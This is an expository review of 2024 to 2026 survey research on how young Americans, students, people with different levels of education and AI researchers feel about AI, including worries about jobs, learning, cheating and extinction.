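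Talev (2026), in *Youth poll*, describes a survey of 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34 that the polling firm Generation Lab conducted for Axios. In it, 27% believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI, though only 3% said it had happened to them. Talev notes that research suggests the real share of job losses is smaller. In the same survey, 35% said it would be very difficult to find a job today, and 43% said it would be somewhat difficult.

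Young people outside the US seem to have similar fears. *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission has found the same worry about jobs among younger workers. Among people of all ages, more expect AI to cause job losses than job growth, according to a Pew survey of 37 countries (Lippert, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, 2026). This makes a purely American cause less likely. But none of these polls included a question about entry-level jobs in particular, and fear of unemployment doesn't explain why young adults have also become more worried about the environment.

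Another idea is that young adults have soured on AI because they use it more and know its faults. The figures on use don't fit this well. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 34% of people aged 30 to 49 use chatbots daily, slightly more than the 31% of under-30s, and the two groups use them for work and for finding information about equally often. The trend over time is no better for the theory. Between 2024 and 2026, chatbot use rose by 20 points among people aged 30 to 49 and by 11 points among under-30s, while concern rose by 4 points in the older group and 16 in the younger. (Pew changed its question about chatbot use in between, but it did so for all ages.)

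The kind of experience people have with AI may matter more than the amount. Among under-30s, 20% say chatbots hurt their creativity and 25% say they help it. Among people aged 30 to 49, 14% say they hurt it and 27% say they help. The difference between the age groups is probably too small to explain the change in concern, but it suggests that some young users dislike how chatbots affect them.

Another possible explanation is that young Americans are pessimistic in general, not only about AI. Cyrus Beschloss, who runs Generation Lab, told Talev that young people are "kind of thumbs-down on everything" and that AI is easy to blame. In the poll, 48% rated the national economy as poor, and "neither" was the most common answer when they were asked which party could better lower the cost of living. This explanation has the advantage that it could account for their views on jobs, medicine and the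 environment as well as their distrust of business.

But the poll can't test this explanation, because it included nobody over 34, and older people may be just as gloomy. General pessimism should also show up in every answer about AI, and it doesn't. Only 26% of Generation Z told Quinnipiac they were not excited at all about AI, compared with 34% of baby boomers. In the Generation Lab poll, 71% said they were at least as comfortable with AI as a year before, though this includes people who were uncomfortable both times.

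Party politics probably explains some of the worry about the environment. In September 2026, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier, and Democrats drove much of the increase (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI*). In the Generation Lab poll, more young people were Democrats (37%) than Republicans (26%). But party can't account for much of the change on the concern question, where Democrats and Republicans are only 7 points apart. Even if 20% of under-30s had switched from Republican to Democrat and adopted their new party's typical view, concern in the age group would have risen by only about 1.4 points.

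The entry-level explanation best fits the general rise in concern, though the evidence for it is mostly circumstantial. A pollster could test it by comparing people of the same age at different career stages. If it is right, a 27-year-old with a secure job should feel about AI much as a 40-year-old does, and a 27-year-old still looking for a first job should be considerably more worried.

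## What do school pupils and university students feel about AI?

American school pupils feel much better about AI than people in their twenties, even though both belong to Generation Z (born 1997 to 2012). University students use AI heavily, but many think it damages learning and makes coursework unfair, and many have reconsidered their degree because of it. Almost all of this evidence is about chatbots and similar tools, so researchers know very little about how students feel about transformative AI.

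### Five emotions

*The AI Paradox* (Gallup, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It surveyed 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29 in February and March 2026. Gallup ran the survey with the Walton Family Foundation, a charity, and GSV Ventures, which invests in education companies. The probability sample has a margin of error of 3.6 percentage points. Gallup reached 695 respondents aged 14 to 18 through parents on its panel, and the other 877 are panel members themselves.

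Respondents said whether they agreed that AI makes them feel each of five emotions. The 2025 figures below come from Gallup's *How American Youth View and Use Artificial Intelligence*, a similar survey of nearly 3,500 people. Gallup added curiosity in 2026, according to *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs* (2026).

| AI makes me feel | 2025 | 2026 | Daily users, 2026 | People who never use AI, 2026 |
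|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | not asked | 49% | 69% | 28% |
| Anxious | 41% | 42% | 28% | 60% |
| Angry | 22% | 31% | 18% | 59% |
| Excited | 36% | 22% | 44% | 4% |
| Hopeful | 27% | 18% | 38% | 2% |

In one year excitement fell by 14 points and hope by 9, while anger rose by 9 and anxiety hardly changed. Respondents could agree with several statements. In 2025, 17% reported both a positive and a negative emotion, and 27% reported none of the four. Someone can be both curious and angry about AI, so the 49% who are curious are not all supporters.

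### Pupils and young adults

Only 656 of the respondents in 2026 were still at school. The other 916 include university students, workers and people who neither study nor work, and Gallup mostly treats them as one group. Walsh (2026) points out in *Frustration, Skepticism* that Gallup also didn't report changes in emotion separately for pupils and adults.

In 2025, 53% of Generation Z adults and 21% of those of school age felt anxious about AI, according to AI Directory, a minor website. *Gen Z's Feelings About AI Use in School and at Work* (Gallagher, 2025) gives the same figure for young adults. The two percentages are consistent with the overall 41% if adults made up a little under two-thirds of the sample, which is about right. Gallup's 2025 report confirms the direction of the difference, as it found that pupils were more likely to feel excited than anxious, while adults were more likely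 to feel anxious than excited.

The gap still existed in 2026, though its size is unclear. People aged 14 to 21 were less anxious than those aged 22 and over, according to *ai anxiety core* in The Up and Up, a newsletter about young people. Zach Hrynowski, a Gallup researcher who worked on the survey, told Axios that the oldest members of Gen Z were the angriest (*Gen Z's fading AI hype*, 2026).

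This gap slightly complicates the comparison between years. Gallup surveyed the same sixteen birth years both times, so the 2026 sample was a year older, and about one birth year had left school between the surveys. If leaving school raised the share who are angry by 32 points, the size of the gap in anxiety, the overall share would rise by only about 2 points. Most of the 9-point rise in anger must have another cause.

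Teenagers look even more favourable in *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026). Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025, through a panel recruited at random. Of these teenagers, 36% expected AI to have a positive effect on them personally over the next 20 years and 15% expected a negative one. They were less sure that society would benefit, with 31% expecting a positive effect and 26% a negative one. Boys were more optimistic than girls, both about themselves (41% to 30%) and about society (35% to 27%).

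When Pew surveyed adults under 30 a few months later, 37% expected AI to be bad for them personally and 48% expected it to be bad for society. Both figures are over 20 points higher than the teenagers', far more than sampling error or a few months of news could plausibly explain. Excluding people who were unsure hardly changes the gap. Among those with an opinion, 18% of teenagers and 42% of young adults expected AI to be bad for them.

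These results bear on whether young adults worry about AI because of their stage of life or their generation. Today's teenagers and most people in their twenties belong to the same generation, so a trait shared by all of Generation Z can't explain why their views differ so much. Stage of life is a better explanation, and it fits the idea that AI threatens entry-level jobs, since 15-year-olds aren't applying for those yet. But teenagers also met chatbots at a younger age, and they may stay more favourable as they grow up. Researchers could find out by tracking whether teenagers' views become less favourable when they leave school.

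### Do people who use AI like it more?

In Gallup's 2026 survey, daily users were eleven times as likely to be excited about AI as people who never use it, and less than a third as likely to be angry. People who like a technology choose to use it more, which would produce these figures even if using AI didn't change anyone's attitude.

Other factors, such as parents, could also influence both use and feelings. Gallup found that pupils use AI much more often when their parents do, and parents who like AI may pass on their enthusiasm as well as the habit. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to change how much people use AI and then measure their feelings, as they can in trials of AI lessons.

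The trend over time gives little support to the idea that using AI makes people feel better about it. The share using AI at least weekly was about the same in both years (47% and 51%), yet feelings got worse. Even among daily users, excitement fell by 18 points and hope by 11. Hrynowski told The 74, in *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of, and angry about, artificial intelligence*, that daily users had also become angrier, but Gallup's report describes their anger and anxiety as statistically similar to the year before.

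Excitement among daily users fell from an implied 62% in 2025 to 44%, and reluctant newcomers probably don't explain the drop. Daily users grew from 19% to 22% of the generation. If all the earlier users had carried on and stayed as excited as before, and none of the newcomers were excited, the figure would still have been about 54%. Many existing users must have lost enthusiasm, unless large numbers of them stopped using AI daily and less enthusiastic people replaced them.

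Students may also use AI because they feel they must, so rising use doesn't necessarily mean they like it more. The Next Web (2026) describes a survey of business students at American University in Washington. The share using AI eleven or more times a week rose from 6.2% in 2024 to 29% in 2026, while the share of interviews that included questions about AI rose from 11.6% to 42.6%. In a national survey by Dartmouth College, 39% of students felt they had to use AI because their peers did (Dartmouth, 2026).

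### Learning, cheating and jobs

Harm to learning is the most widespread worry. Eight in ten of Gallup's respondents thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would make learning more difficult, including 74% of pupils and 83% of adults (K-12 Dive). But the question was about AI "designed to mainly complete tasks faster", and people may think better of AI designed to teach. In Pew's survey of teenagers, about a third thought today's AI would teach a skill better than a human professional, and about a quarter thought it would do worse. Teaching was the only one of six tasks for which "better" answers outnumbered "worse" ones.

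University students see both harm and benefit in AI tools. *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026) describes the Dartmouth survey of 1,003 students at four-year colleges across the United States and 1,201 Dartmouth undergraduates. In the national sample, 84% said that using AI for writing can hurt writing skills, and 61% used AI to explain difficult concepts. HEPI's *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (2026) found that 94% of 1,054 British undergraduates used generative AI to help with assessed work. Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026) reports that British students are submitting work they cannot fully explain.

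Many students also think AI cheating is unfair. In the Dartmouth survey, 70% of American students said that AI had made take-home work unfair. Only 8% said they copied and pasted AI text with little editing, but 50% thought their peers did. Some students probably hide their own cheating, and some probably overestimate other people's. Both figures could also be accurate, because a few cheats in a class are enough for everyone else to say that their peers cheat.

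In 2026, 41% of pupils told Gallup that most or all of their classmates used AI when they weren't supposed to, up from 32% in 2025. The response to cheating can also harm honest students. *As AI Changes How Students Approach College, Old Challenges Persist* (Flaherty, 2026) found that a quarter of 5,034 American undergraduates had changed how they write to avoid being wrongly flagged by AI detectors.

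AI has led some students to change what they study. In Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*, 42% of students on bachelor's degrees said AI had made them give at least a fair amount of thought to changing their major, as did 56% of those on associate degrees, which usually take two years. Of all students surveyed, 16% said they had already changed major because of AI. Gallup surveyed 3,801 students with the Lumina Foundation in October 2025. They were aged 18 to 59, so not all were young.

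The 16% figure needs particular caution because the sample came from an opt-in panel, where bogus respondents tend to inflate figures for uncommon behaviour. This problem affects the 42% figure less, but thinking about a change is only a weak sign of worry, since a student might be considering a move *into* a subject because of AI. About one in seven said that preparing for AI and other new technology was an important reason for enrolling.

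Students outside the United States are also worried. *AI jumps to second-biggest concern for undergraduates around the world* (Kitson, 2026) reports research by the Global Undergraduate Awards in which 55% of undergraduates named AI as a concern, up from 48% in 2025. *AI ‘double-edged sword’ increases anxiety among students* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes a survey in which students saw AI as both essential knowledge and a threat to their employability.

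But many students are optimistic about their own prospects. In Flaherty's report, 80% agreed that their college was preparing them well for today's job market. At Dartmouth, 84% said AI was changing jobs in their field but not necessarily eliminating them. Dartmouth is highly selective, and its graduates have better prospects than most. Still, the contrast with the 75% of young adults who expect fewer jobs nationally resembles a pattern among adults of all ages, who worry more about the country's jobs than about their own.

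Of these worries, the one about jobs best explains why anger has grown. The share of Generation Z who thought AI would hurt their ability to think carefully was 49% in 2025 and 42% in 2026, and the share who thought it would hurt their creativity went from 36% to 38%. Among those with jobs, the share who said the risks of AI in the workforce outweigh the benefits rose from 37% to 48%. Worry about learning is more common, but it doesn't seem to have increased. Suspicion of classmates did increase, so cheating may have contributed to the anger among pupils. Excitement may have fallen because fewer people now think AI helps them work faster (56%, down from 66%).

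### Differences by field of study

At Dartmouth, 70% of science students said AI deepens understanding, compared with 48% of arts and humanities students. Science students were also more likely to say it makes them confident in their reasoning (57% to 40%). Across 24 opinion questions, differences between fields were twice as large as differences between year groups. Only around 110 arts and humanities students responded, so the two percentage gaps have a margin of error of about 10 points, but both are probably real at Dartmouth. They may not hold elsewhere, since about a quarter of Dartmouth's undergraduates responded and the college did not weight their answers.

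Students in technical fields are at least as worried about their careers as other students. Technology students were the most likely to consider changing their major in the Gallup and Lumina survey (Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *AI Pushing Students to Consider Changing Majors*), and students on vocational programmes were also among the most likely (GZERO Media, 2026). 60% of men had considered it, compared with 38% of women, though Generation Z men use AI slightly more than women do. A programming student can find AI an excellent tutor and still worry about competing with it for jobs.

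The older *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) found no such difference in career worries. About 45% of Harvard students worried that AI would harm their career plans, and the share was similar for nearly every type of career. However, the groups were small, from 32 to 91 students, and AI was much less capable at programming in spring 2024. *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed computer science students directly but had only 28 respondents. Their average agreement that AI made them anxious about their careers was 4.54 out of 7, barely above the midpoint.

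### Feelings about transformative AI

Gallup's emotion questions are little help in gauging feelings about transformative AI, because the survey defined AI as technology that creates new content on request, "such as writing, brainstorming or creating images". Some of the 42% who feel anxious may be worried about human extinction, but the survey can't distinguish them from people worried about an essay or a job interview.

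The Harvard survey, with 273 usable responses, is one of the few student surveys to cover more powerful AI. About 40% of respondents expected AI to be more capable than humans in almost all regards within 30 years, and about 40% agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement with the statement about extinction was more common among the 98 who had taken a class on AI. In 2023, 59% of Americans agreed with the same statement, so students may have been less alarmed than the public, but some of the gap could be because the Harvard survey offered a neutral answer.

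Few students brought up extinction without prompting. When the Harvard survey asked for their biggest concerns about generative AI, 44 of the 134 answers were about job loss and 9 were about extinction. Similarly, about one in ten of the Pew teenagers who expected AI to be bad for society mentioned AI as a threat or its potential for misuse, which is about 3% of all the teenagers surveyed. One girl wrote that "the wrong person could make AI turn against humans."

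Evidence from 2026 is even thinner. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard talk on extinction from AI. The 89 people who answered both before and after the talk had all chosen to attend, and they included 4 undergraduates and 9 graduate students or postdocs. The evidence on a future without work is mainly individual comments. One young person told the newsletter The Up and Up that they feared "not having time to work in a meaningful career", and students on a call with the newsletter spoke of the "death of the dream job". These comments show that some young people feel this way, but not how many, or how badly it affects them.

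Hirabayashi and colleagues recommended that Harvard offer mental health support and a course on finding meaning in an automated world. They based this on what students expected AI to do and reported no measure of distress. A student who expects machines to surpass humans within 30 years could be thrilled, frightened or mostly indifferent.

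## Does education or knowledge make people more favourable to AI?

Americans with a university degree are more excited about AI than other Americans, but they are also more concerned about it and more likely to want the government to regulate it. People who say they know a lot about AI have similarly mixed attitudes. Frequent users are far more favourable than people who never use it, while people who do badly in tests of AI knowledge may be keener to use it than people who do well. These results don't contradict each other, because schooling, self-rated knowledge, tested knowledge and use are different things.

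### Schooling

Quinnipiac University published the answers to its March 2026 poll separately for people with and without a four-year degree.

| Share of US adults, March 2026 | Four-year degree | No four-year degree |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat excited about AI | 43% | 31% |
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI | 86% | 77% |
| Expect more harm than good in day-to-day life | 51% | 58% |
| Expect more harm than good in health care | 39% | 47% |
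| Expect more harm than good in education | 64% | 64% |
| Expect fewer job opportunities | 73% | 68% |
| Say the government does too little to regulate AI | 80% | 71% |
| Have never used AI tools | 16% | 33% |

Judging by the totals, a little over a third of the sample had a degree, so the margin of error for most of these gaps is about 7 points. The differences in excitement, concern and support for regulation are probably real, though their exact size is uncertain. The 5-point difference on jobs could easily be chance.

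Among graduates, the share who were excited and the share who were concerned add up to 129%, so at least 29% were both. Among everyone else, at least 8% were both. In its concern question, Pew asks only how the two feelings compare, so the answers can't show that graduates report more of both.

Graduates are also less likely than people without a degree to distrust information from AI, but about as likely to trust it. Only 19% of graduates said they could hardly ever trust it, compared with 32% of people without a degree, while the shares who trusted it most of the time or more were similar (22% and 19%). Most graduates (58%) chose "only some of the time".

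NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), based on a national survey of 1,090 adults in November 2025, found large differences by education in use of AI and trust in it, but not in expectations of its effect on the country. Half of people with a high school education or less used AI in their personal lives, compared with 78% of people with a bachelor's degree. In the first group, 41% had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 61% in the second. Yet 52% of the first group and 54% of the second thought AI would make American society worse over the next 20 years. People with some college education were the most negative, at 59%.

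College graduates are more worried than the least educated people about at least one issue, AI's effect on the environment. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC), reports a 2025 poll in which 45% of college graduates were at least very concerned about this effect, compared with 25% of people who had not finished high school.

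### Income, occupation and party

Graduates earn more than other people, do different jobs and vote differently, and any of these could produce an apparent effect of education.

Income may well explain graduates' excitement about AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of people in households earning over $200,000 were excited about AI, compared with 29% in households earning under $50,000. The richest group was also the only one in which more people expected AI to do good than harm in their daily lives (52% to 41%). But income can't explain why graduates are more concerned, because the richest households were slightly less concerned than the poorest. It also can't explain graduates' support for regulation, because support was between 74% and 77% at every income level.

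Occupation may also explain some of graduates' optimism. White-collar workers were more likely than blue-collar workers to expect AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives (43% to 32%), and among people with jobs, 66% of graduates called their work white-collar, compared with 23% of non-graduates. If job type alone caused that 11-point difference, it would account for roughly 3 to 5 points of the 9-point gap between graduates and non-graduates on the same question. This is probably an upper limit, since white-collar workers may be more optimistic partly because of their education.

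Party works in the opposite direction from income. Democrats were less excited than Republicans (31% to 38%), more concerned (89% to 78%) and much more likely to say the government does too little to regulate AI (88% to 59%). American graduates lean Democratic, so party should make them look more worried and more favourable to regulation, but the effect is probably modest. If the Democratic share were ten points higher among graduates than among non-graduates, and the Republican share ten points lower, party would explain about 3 points of the 9-point gap between the two groups on regulation and only 1 point of the 9-point gap on concern.

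Income and occupation could account for a good part of graduates' excitement about AI, and political party could account for a smaller part of their concern. These estimates are rough because the published tables show only one characteristic at a time. Researchers with access to the individual answers could compare graduates and non-graduates of the same party, income and job.

### Twenty-five countries

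In about half of the 25 countries Pew surveyed for *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), mainly feeling concerned about AI in daily life was more common among less educated people than among better educated ones. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned and 42% felt both equally.

In several of those countries, less educated people were also less likely to give an answer. People who don't answer lower the concerned share in their group, so the gap in concern would be wider among people with an opinion.

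Age complicates the comparison between education groups. Adults aged 50 and over were more concerned than those aged 18 to 34 in most of the countries surveyed, by 59% to 18% in Greece. Where schooling expanded within living memory, older people tend to have had less of it, so a difference between generations will also show up as a difference between education groups. The United States had only a small age gap in that survey, which may be one reason its education pattern looks different.

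In many of the countries surveyed, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited about it. In South Korea, 39% of them were, compared with 19% of people who had heard a little. In Greece, 20% of people who were online almost constantly were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of those online less often, but the constant users were probably also much younger.

### Self-rated knowledge and use

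Quinnipiac also asked people how much they felt they knew about AI.

| Share of US adults, March 2026 | A great deal | A good amount | Just some | Hardly anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat excited | 44% | 44% | 37% | 12% |
| Not excited at all | 36% | 24% | 28% | 54% |
| Very concerned | 50% | 39% | 35% | 31% |
| Expect more harm than good in day-to-day life | 54% | 53% | 55% | 61% |
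| Expect more good than harm in day-to-day life | 40% | 40% | 33% | 22% |

Knowing about AI, or at least feeling that one does, seems to be linked more to strong feelings about it than to favourable ones. People who feel they know more are both more excited and more likely to be very concerned. They are also more likely to give an opinion. Of those who claimed to know a great deal, 5% could not say whether AI would do more harm or good, compared with 17% of those who claimed to know hardly anything.

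Age can't explain the rise in strong concern. Younger people rate their knowledge much higher than older people do, but Generation Z and baby boomers were about equally likely to be very concerned (35% and 39%).

This pattern may partly explain why graduates are both more excited and more concerned. A quarter of people without a degree said they knew hardly anything about AI, compared with 9% of graduates. If self-rated knowledge affected feelings in the same way in both groups, the differences in their ratings would account for about 5 points of the 12-point gap in excitement and about 2 points of the 9-point gap in concern. Quinnipiac did not publish answers to its regulation question by self-rated knowledge, so the same estimate can't be made for views on regulation.

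The pattern for AI use is much simpler, with more frequent users holding more favourable attitudes. In NORC's survey, 66% of daily users thought AI would make society better, compared with 50% of weekly users, 30% of occasional users and 19% of people who never used it. Occasional users were almost as likely as non-users to expect society to get worse (63% and 65%), so occasional use doesn't seem to go with much optimism. Trust was also higher among more frequent users, ranging from 20% of non-users to 80% of daily users.

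NORC concludes that familiarity appears to build confidence, but as with the pupils in Gallup's surveys, the figures would look the same if people who trust AI simply use it more. NORC's results by education also count somewhat against its conclusion. Graduates used AI much more than people who stopped at high school, yet they were no more optimistic about its effect on society. Either using AI does little to make people optimistic, or something else about graduates offsets the effect.

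### The deficit model

The *deficit model* is the belief that people oppose a technology because they lack knowledge, and that information will win them over. Surveys can test whether opponents know less than supporters, but testing whether teaching them would change their minds requires an experiment.

Researchers have tested the first claim on science since the 1980s. In *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008) combined 193 national random samples collected in 40 countries between 1989 and 2004. Respondents had taken short quizzes with statements such as "Lasers work by focusing sound waves" (false). For each sample, the researchers estimated how attitudes varied with quiz scores among people of the same age, sex and education.

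On average, someone whose score was one standard deviation higher had an attitude 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. For general knowledge and attitudes to science in general, the figure was 0.14. The relationship is real but very small. Suppose that half the public is favourable, attitudes follow a bell curve, and knowledge causes the whole relationship. Raising everybody's knowledge by one standard deviation would be a huge educational achievement, taking a typical person past about five-sixths of the public as it was before. Using the 0.14 figure, it would raise the favourable share from 50% to about 56%.

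The relationship between knowledge and attitudes almost disappeared for genetically modified (GM) food, where it was about 0.03, and was slightly negative for environmental science. Knowledge of biology predicted attitudes to GM food better than general knowledge did, but that relationship was still only about 0.07. The subject of the question mattered much more than the country, which accounted for about a tenth of the variation.

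*Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found much the same for attitudes to science in general in a survey of 149,014 people in 144 countries. The standardised relationship between knowledge and attitudes was 0.16, and it was positive in every country except Morocco. The measure of knowledge was crude, with three questions, one of which asked whether people had ever heard of a vaccine. Among people with similar science knowledge, income and science teaching, those who had been to university were no more favourable to science than those who had left after primary school.

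These studies were about science in general and older technologies. People probably see AI more as they see GM food than as they see science in general, because they have particular products, companies and dangers in mind. If so, knowledge should make little difference to whether they approve of it.

Knowledge can also push people in opposite directions, so an average effect near zero can hide large ones. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2012) found that Americans with more scientific knowledge and better numerical skills were no more concerned about climate change than others, but were more divided by cultural outlook. Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff (2017) found that Americans with more education and science knowledge were also more divided, along political or religious lines, on stem cell research, the Big Bang, evolution and climate change, but found little such division on nanotechnology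 and GM food. One interpretation is that people use what they know to defend their own side's position, which can only happen once the sides have taken positions.

AI may be becoming a politically divided issue. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious. If AI is becoming like climate change, the gap between the parties should be wider among graduates than among non-graduates. Quinnipiac's tables can't show whether it is, because they report results by party and by education separately.

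The best support for the deficit model comes from research on the most extreme opponents of a technology. Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2019) found that the more strongly people opposed GM food, the less they knew about science and genetics, and the better they thought they understood GM food. They found the same pattern for gene therapy but not for climate change. Extreme opponents are therefore hard to reach with information, because people who think they already understand a subject have little reason to listen.

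Some opponents of AI may overestimate how much they know about it. In Quinnipiac's poll, people who claimed to know a great deal were more likely to say they were not excited at all than people who claimed to know a good amount. But some of those who claimed to know a great deal may be experts with good reasons for their view, and we can't tell from a self-rating whether someone is an expert or overconfident.

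### Do people want AI more when they understand it less?

AI literacy is knowledge of what AI systems are, how they work and where they fail. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, measured it with a test in most of their seven studies and found that people who knew less were generally more willing to use AI. In four polls, 64% to 74% of respondents predicted the opposite, and all 36 executives the researchers asked at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at people who knew more about AI.

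Tully and colleagues think this is because AI seems like magic to people who don't know how it works. When a program judges whether a joke is funny, someone who knows little about AI may be awed because they feel it must have a sense of humour, while someone who knows that the program is matching patterns is less impressed.

The studies used different measures:

- Across 27 countries, people in those with more AI specialists were less receptive to AI products. The number of specialists is a poor guide to what the general public knows, however.
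- Among 234 American undergraduates, those who got fewer of 25 test questions right were more willing to let AI do their written assignments. Ten fewer correct answers went with half a point more willingness on a five-point scale.
- Among 401 online workers, those with lower scores on a 17-question test said they had used AI tools more often in the past six months.
- Among 1,006 American adults, those with lower scores were more willing to have AI rather than a human do five tasks, such as inventing a funny story. They were also more likely to agree that AI seemed magical, which statistically accounted for part of the difference.
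- Two further studies compared different kinds of task. For tasks that seem to need human qualities, people with lower scores preferred AI more than people with higher scores did. For tasks that don't, such as calculations, this difference shrank in one study and reversed in the other.

In the remaining study, researchers asked 1,000 people about AI products in general. A person one standard deviation lower in AI literacy was only about 0.1 points more receptive to using them on a seven-point scale. Being more receptive did not mean having a more favourable attitude, as people with lower literacy scores were also more afraid that AI would turn against humans or make them obsolete, and thought it less capable.

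Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the data on past use and confirmed the overall result, but found that it came mostly from less common tools, such as image generators and AI health apps. For each standard deviation increase in AI literacy, the odds of having used one of these tools were about a third lower. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the relationship was weak, and its statistical significance depended on which other characteristics the analysis controlled for. The reanalysis covers only one of the seven studies, and Inouzhe Valdes chose to separate the tools after the data were available.

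Careless answers could also explain many of these results. The last five of the seven studies used opt-in samples, where some respondents click at random. Random clicking produces low test scores and answers that average near the middle of any scale. For each of the less common tools, between 65% and 78% of the online workers had never used it, so random answers would greatly exaggerate use among low scorers. If attentive people mostly prefer a human to tell a funny story and AI to do calculations, random answers would also produce the reversal between the two kinds of task.

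Another result from the study of past use fits this explanation. People who knew less about history, biology, geography and literature also reported using AI more. In national surveys, by contrast, graduates use AI much more than non-graduates. General knowledge and schooling are different, but they usually go together.

There is also evidence that random clicking doesn't explain the finding. Tully and colleagues removed people who failed simple attention checks, although Mercer's work suggests that such checks miss many bogus respondents. The undergraduates took part in a laboratory, and their result held even without those who failed a check. Random clicking can't explain the comparison of countries either. The finding may well be right, but it needs to be replicated in a randomly recruited sample.

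Even if it is right, it doesn't show that teaching people about AI would put them off it. The researchers measured what people knew and did not try to change it. (AI researchers, who know the most, are a poor test case, because they chose to work on AI.)

The evidence on transformative AI is thinner, and it conflicts. Tully and colleagues found more fear for humanity among people who scored low on their test. But in the Bryson Gillette survey, those who did best on a test of what AI can already do were the most likely to call extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI. The two tests may measure different things. People who know how a language model works may find it less mysterious, but knowing how much AI can already do may lead people to expect more of its successors and worry more about them.

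### Awareness and concern over time

Wilkins (2026), in *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out*, notes that the share of Americans who call themselves knowledgeable about AI rose 6 points between 2024 and 2026, to 70%, and that negative views have also increased. The article's title implies that the first trend caused the second.

Pew's figures seem to support this at first. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *ICYMI* (2026), and 52% in 2026. Gottfried and colleagues report that the share who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026. (Pew dropped a short introduction to the awareness question in 2026, which may have affected the last figure slightly.)

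But concern and awareness did not rise at the same time. Between 2022 and 2023, concern rose by 14 points, while the share who had heard a lot rose by only 7. Over the next three years, that share rose by another 15 points, but concern did not rise. Gallup's figures track awareness even less closely. The share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, while awareness grew quickly, and rose again only in a year when awareness hardly changed.

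Any two things that rise over the same few years will look related, even if neither causes the other. ChatGPT's release is an obvious common cause here, since it gave people more to read about AI and more to worry about. It's also possible that worry leads people to follow news about AI, rather than the reverse.

Comparing people at a single point in time gives a different result from the trend. In the year of the poll Wilkins cites, Americans who said they knew hardly anything about AI were the most likely to expect it to do more harm than good.

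## How do AI researchers' views differ from the public's, and why?

AI researchers are much more positive about AI than the public is. In recent surveys they expected far greater benefits, though they shared many of the public's worries and were about as likely to want stronger regulation. They also disagree with one another about transformative AI, especially whether humans could control it. The gap between researchers and the public is probably due more to who becomes a researcher and what researchers stand to gain than to how much they know, but the surveys don't measure these causes separately.

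### Four comparisons

The best-known figures come from *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), for which Pew Research Center asked the American public and AI experts the same questions in 2024. Pew found that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Among experts, 47% were mainly excited about AI and 15% mainly concerned, compared with 11% and 51% of the public. Pew counted people as experts if they lived in the United States, worked on AI or a related subject, and had written for or presented at one of 21 AI conferences. Some of these conferences dealt with business, policy or ethics, so not all of the experts build AI systems.

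University College London (UCL) ran a larger survey in the summer of 2024 and first reported it in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) later analysed responses from 4,260 people worldwide who had written AI papers and compared them with those of British adults whom the Office for National Statistics surveyed in 2023.

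*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) used 71 short scenarios about AI ten years from now, ranging from driverless cars to the destruction of humanity. Each participant rated a random 15 of them for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall value. The experts were academics, most of them in Germany, with at least basic knowledge of AI and more than a year's experience.

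*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) is the newest comparison and uses answers from 2025. Its "practitioners" are people who work on AI in universities or companies and rated their knowledge of AI at least 3 out of 5.

| Survey | Researchers | Public | Measure | Researchers' answer | Public's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | 1,013 | 5,410 | Expect a positive effect on the US | 56% | 17% |
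| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 | UK survey, 2023 | Risks outweigh benefits | 9% | 28% |
| Brauner and colleagues | 119 | 1,100 | Average value of scenarios (−100 to 100) | −4 | −20 |
| Loakman and Lin | 76 | 212 | Negative effect on society now | 46% | 83% |

Nobody has a complete list of AI researchers, so none of these expert samples is a probability sample. The UCL team invited 99,516 authors and analysed responses from about 4% of them. Loakman and Lin recruited through university email lists, Reddit and a survey-swapping site, which may be why both groups were so negative. Their figures don't reliably show how many people in either group dislike AI, but the 37-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

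In Pew's survey, 76% of experts and 24% of the public expected AI to benefit them personally. A third of the public didn't know, but that doesn't explain the gap, because the figures were still 84% and 36% among people who gave an opinion.

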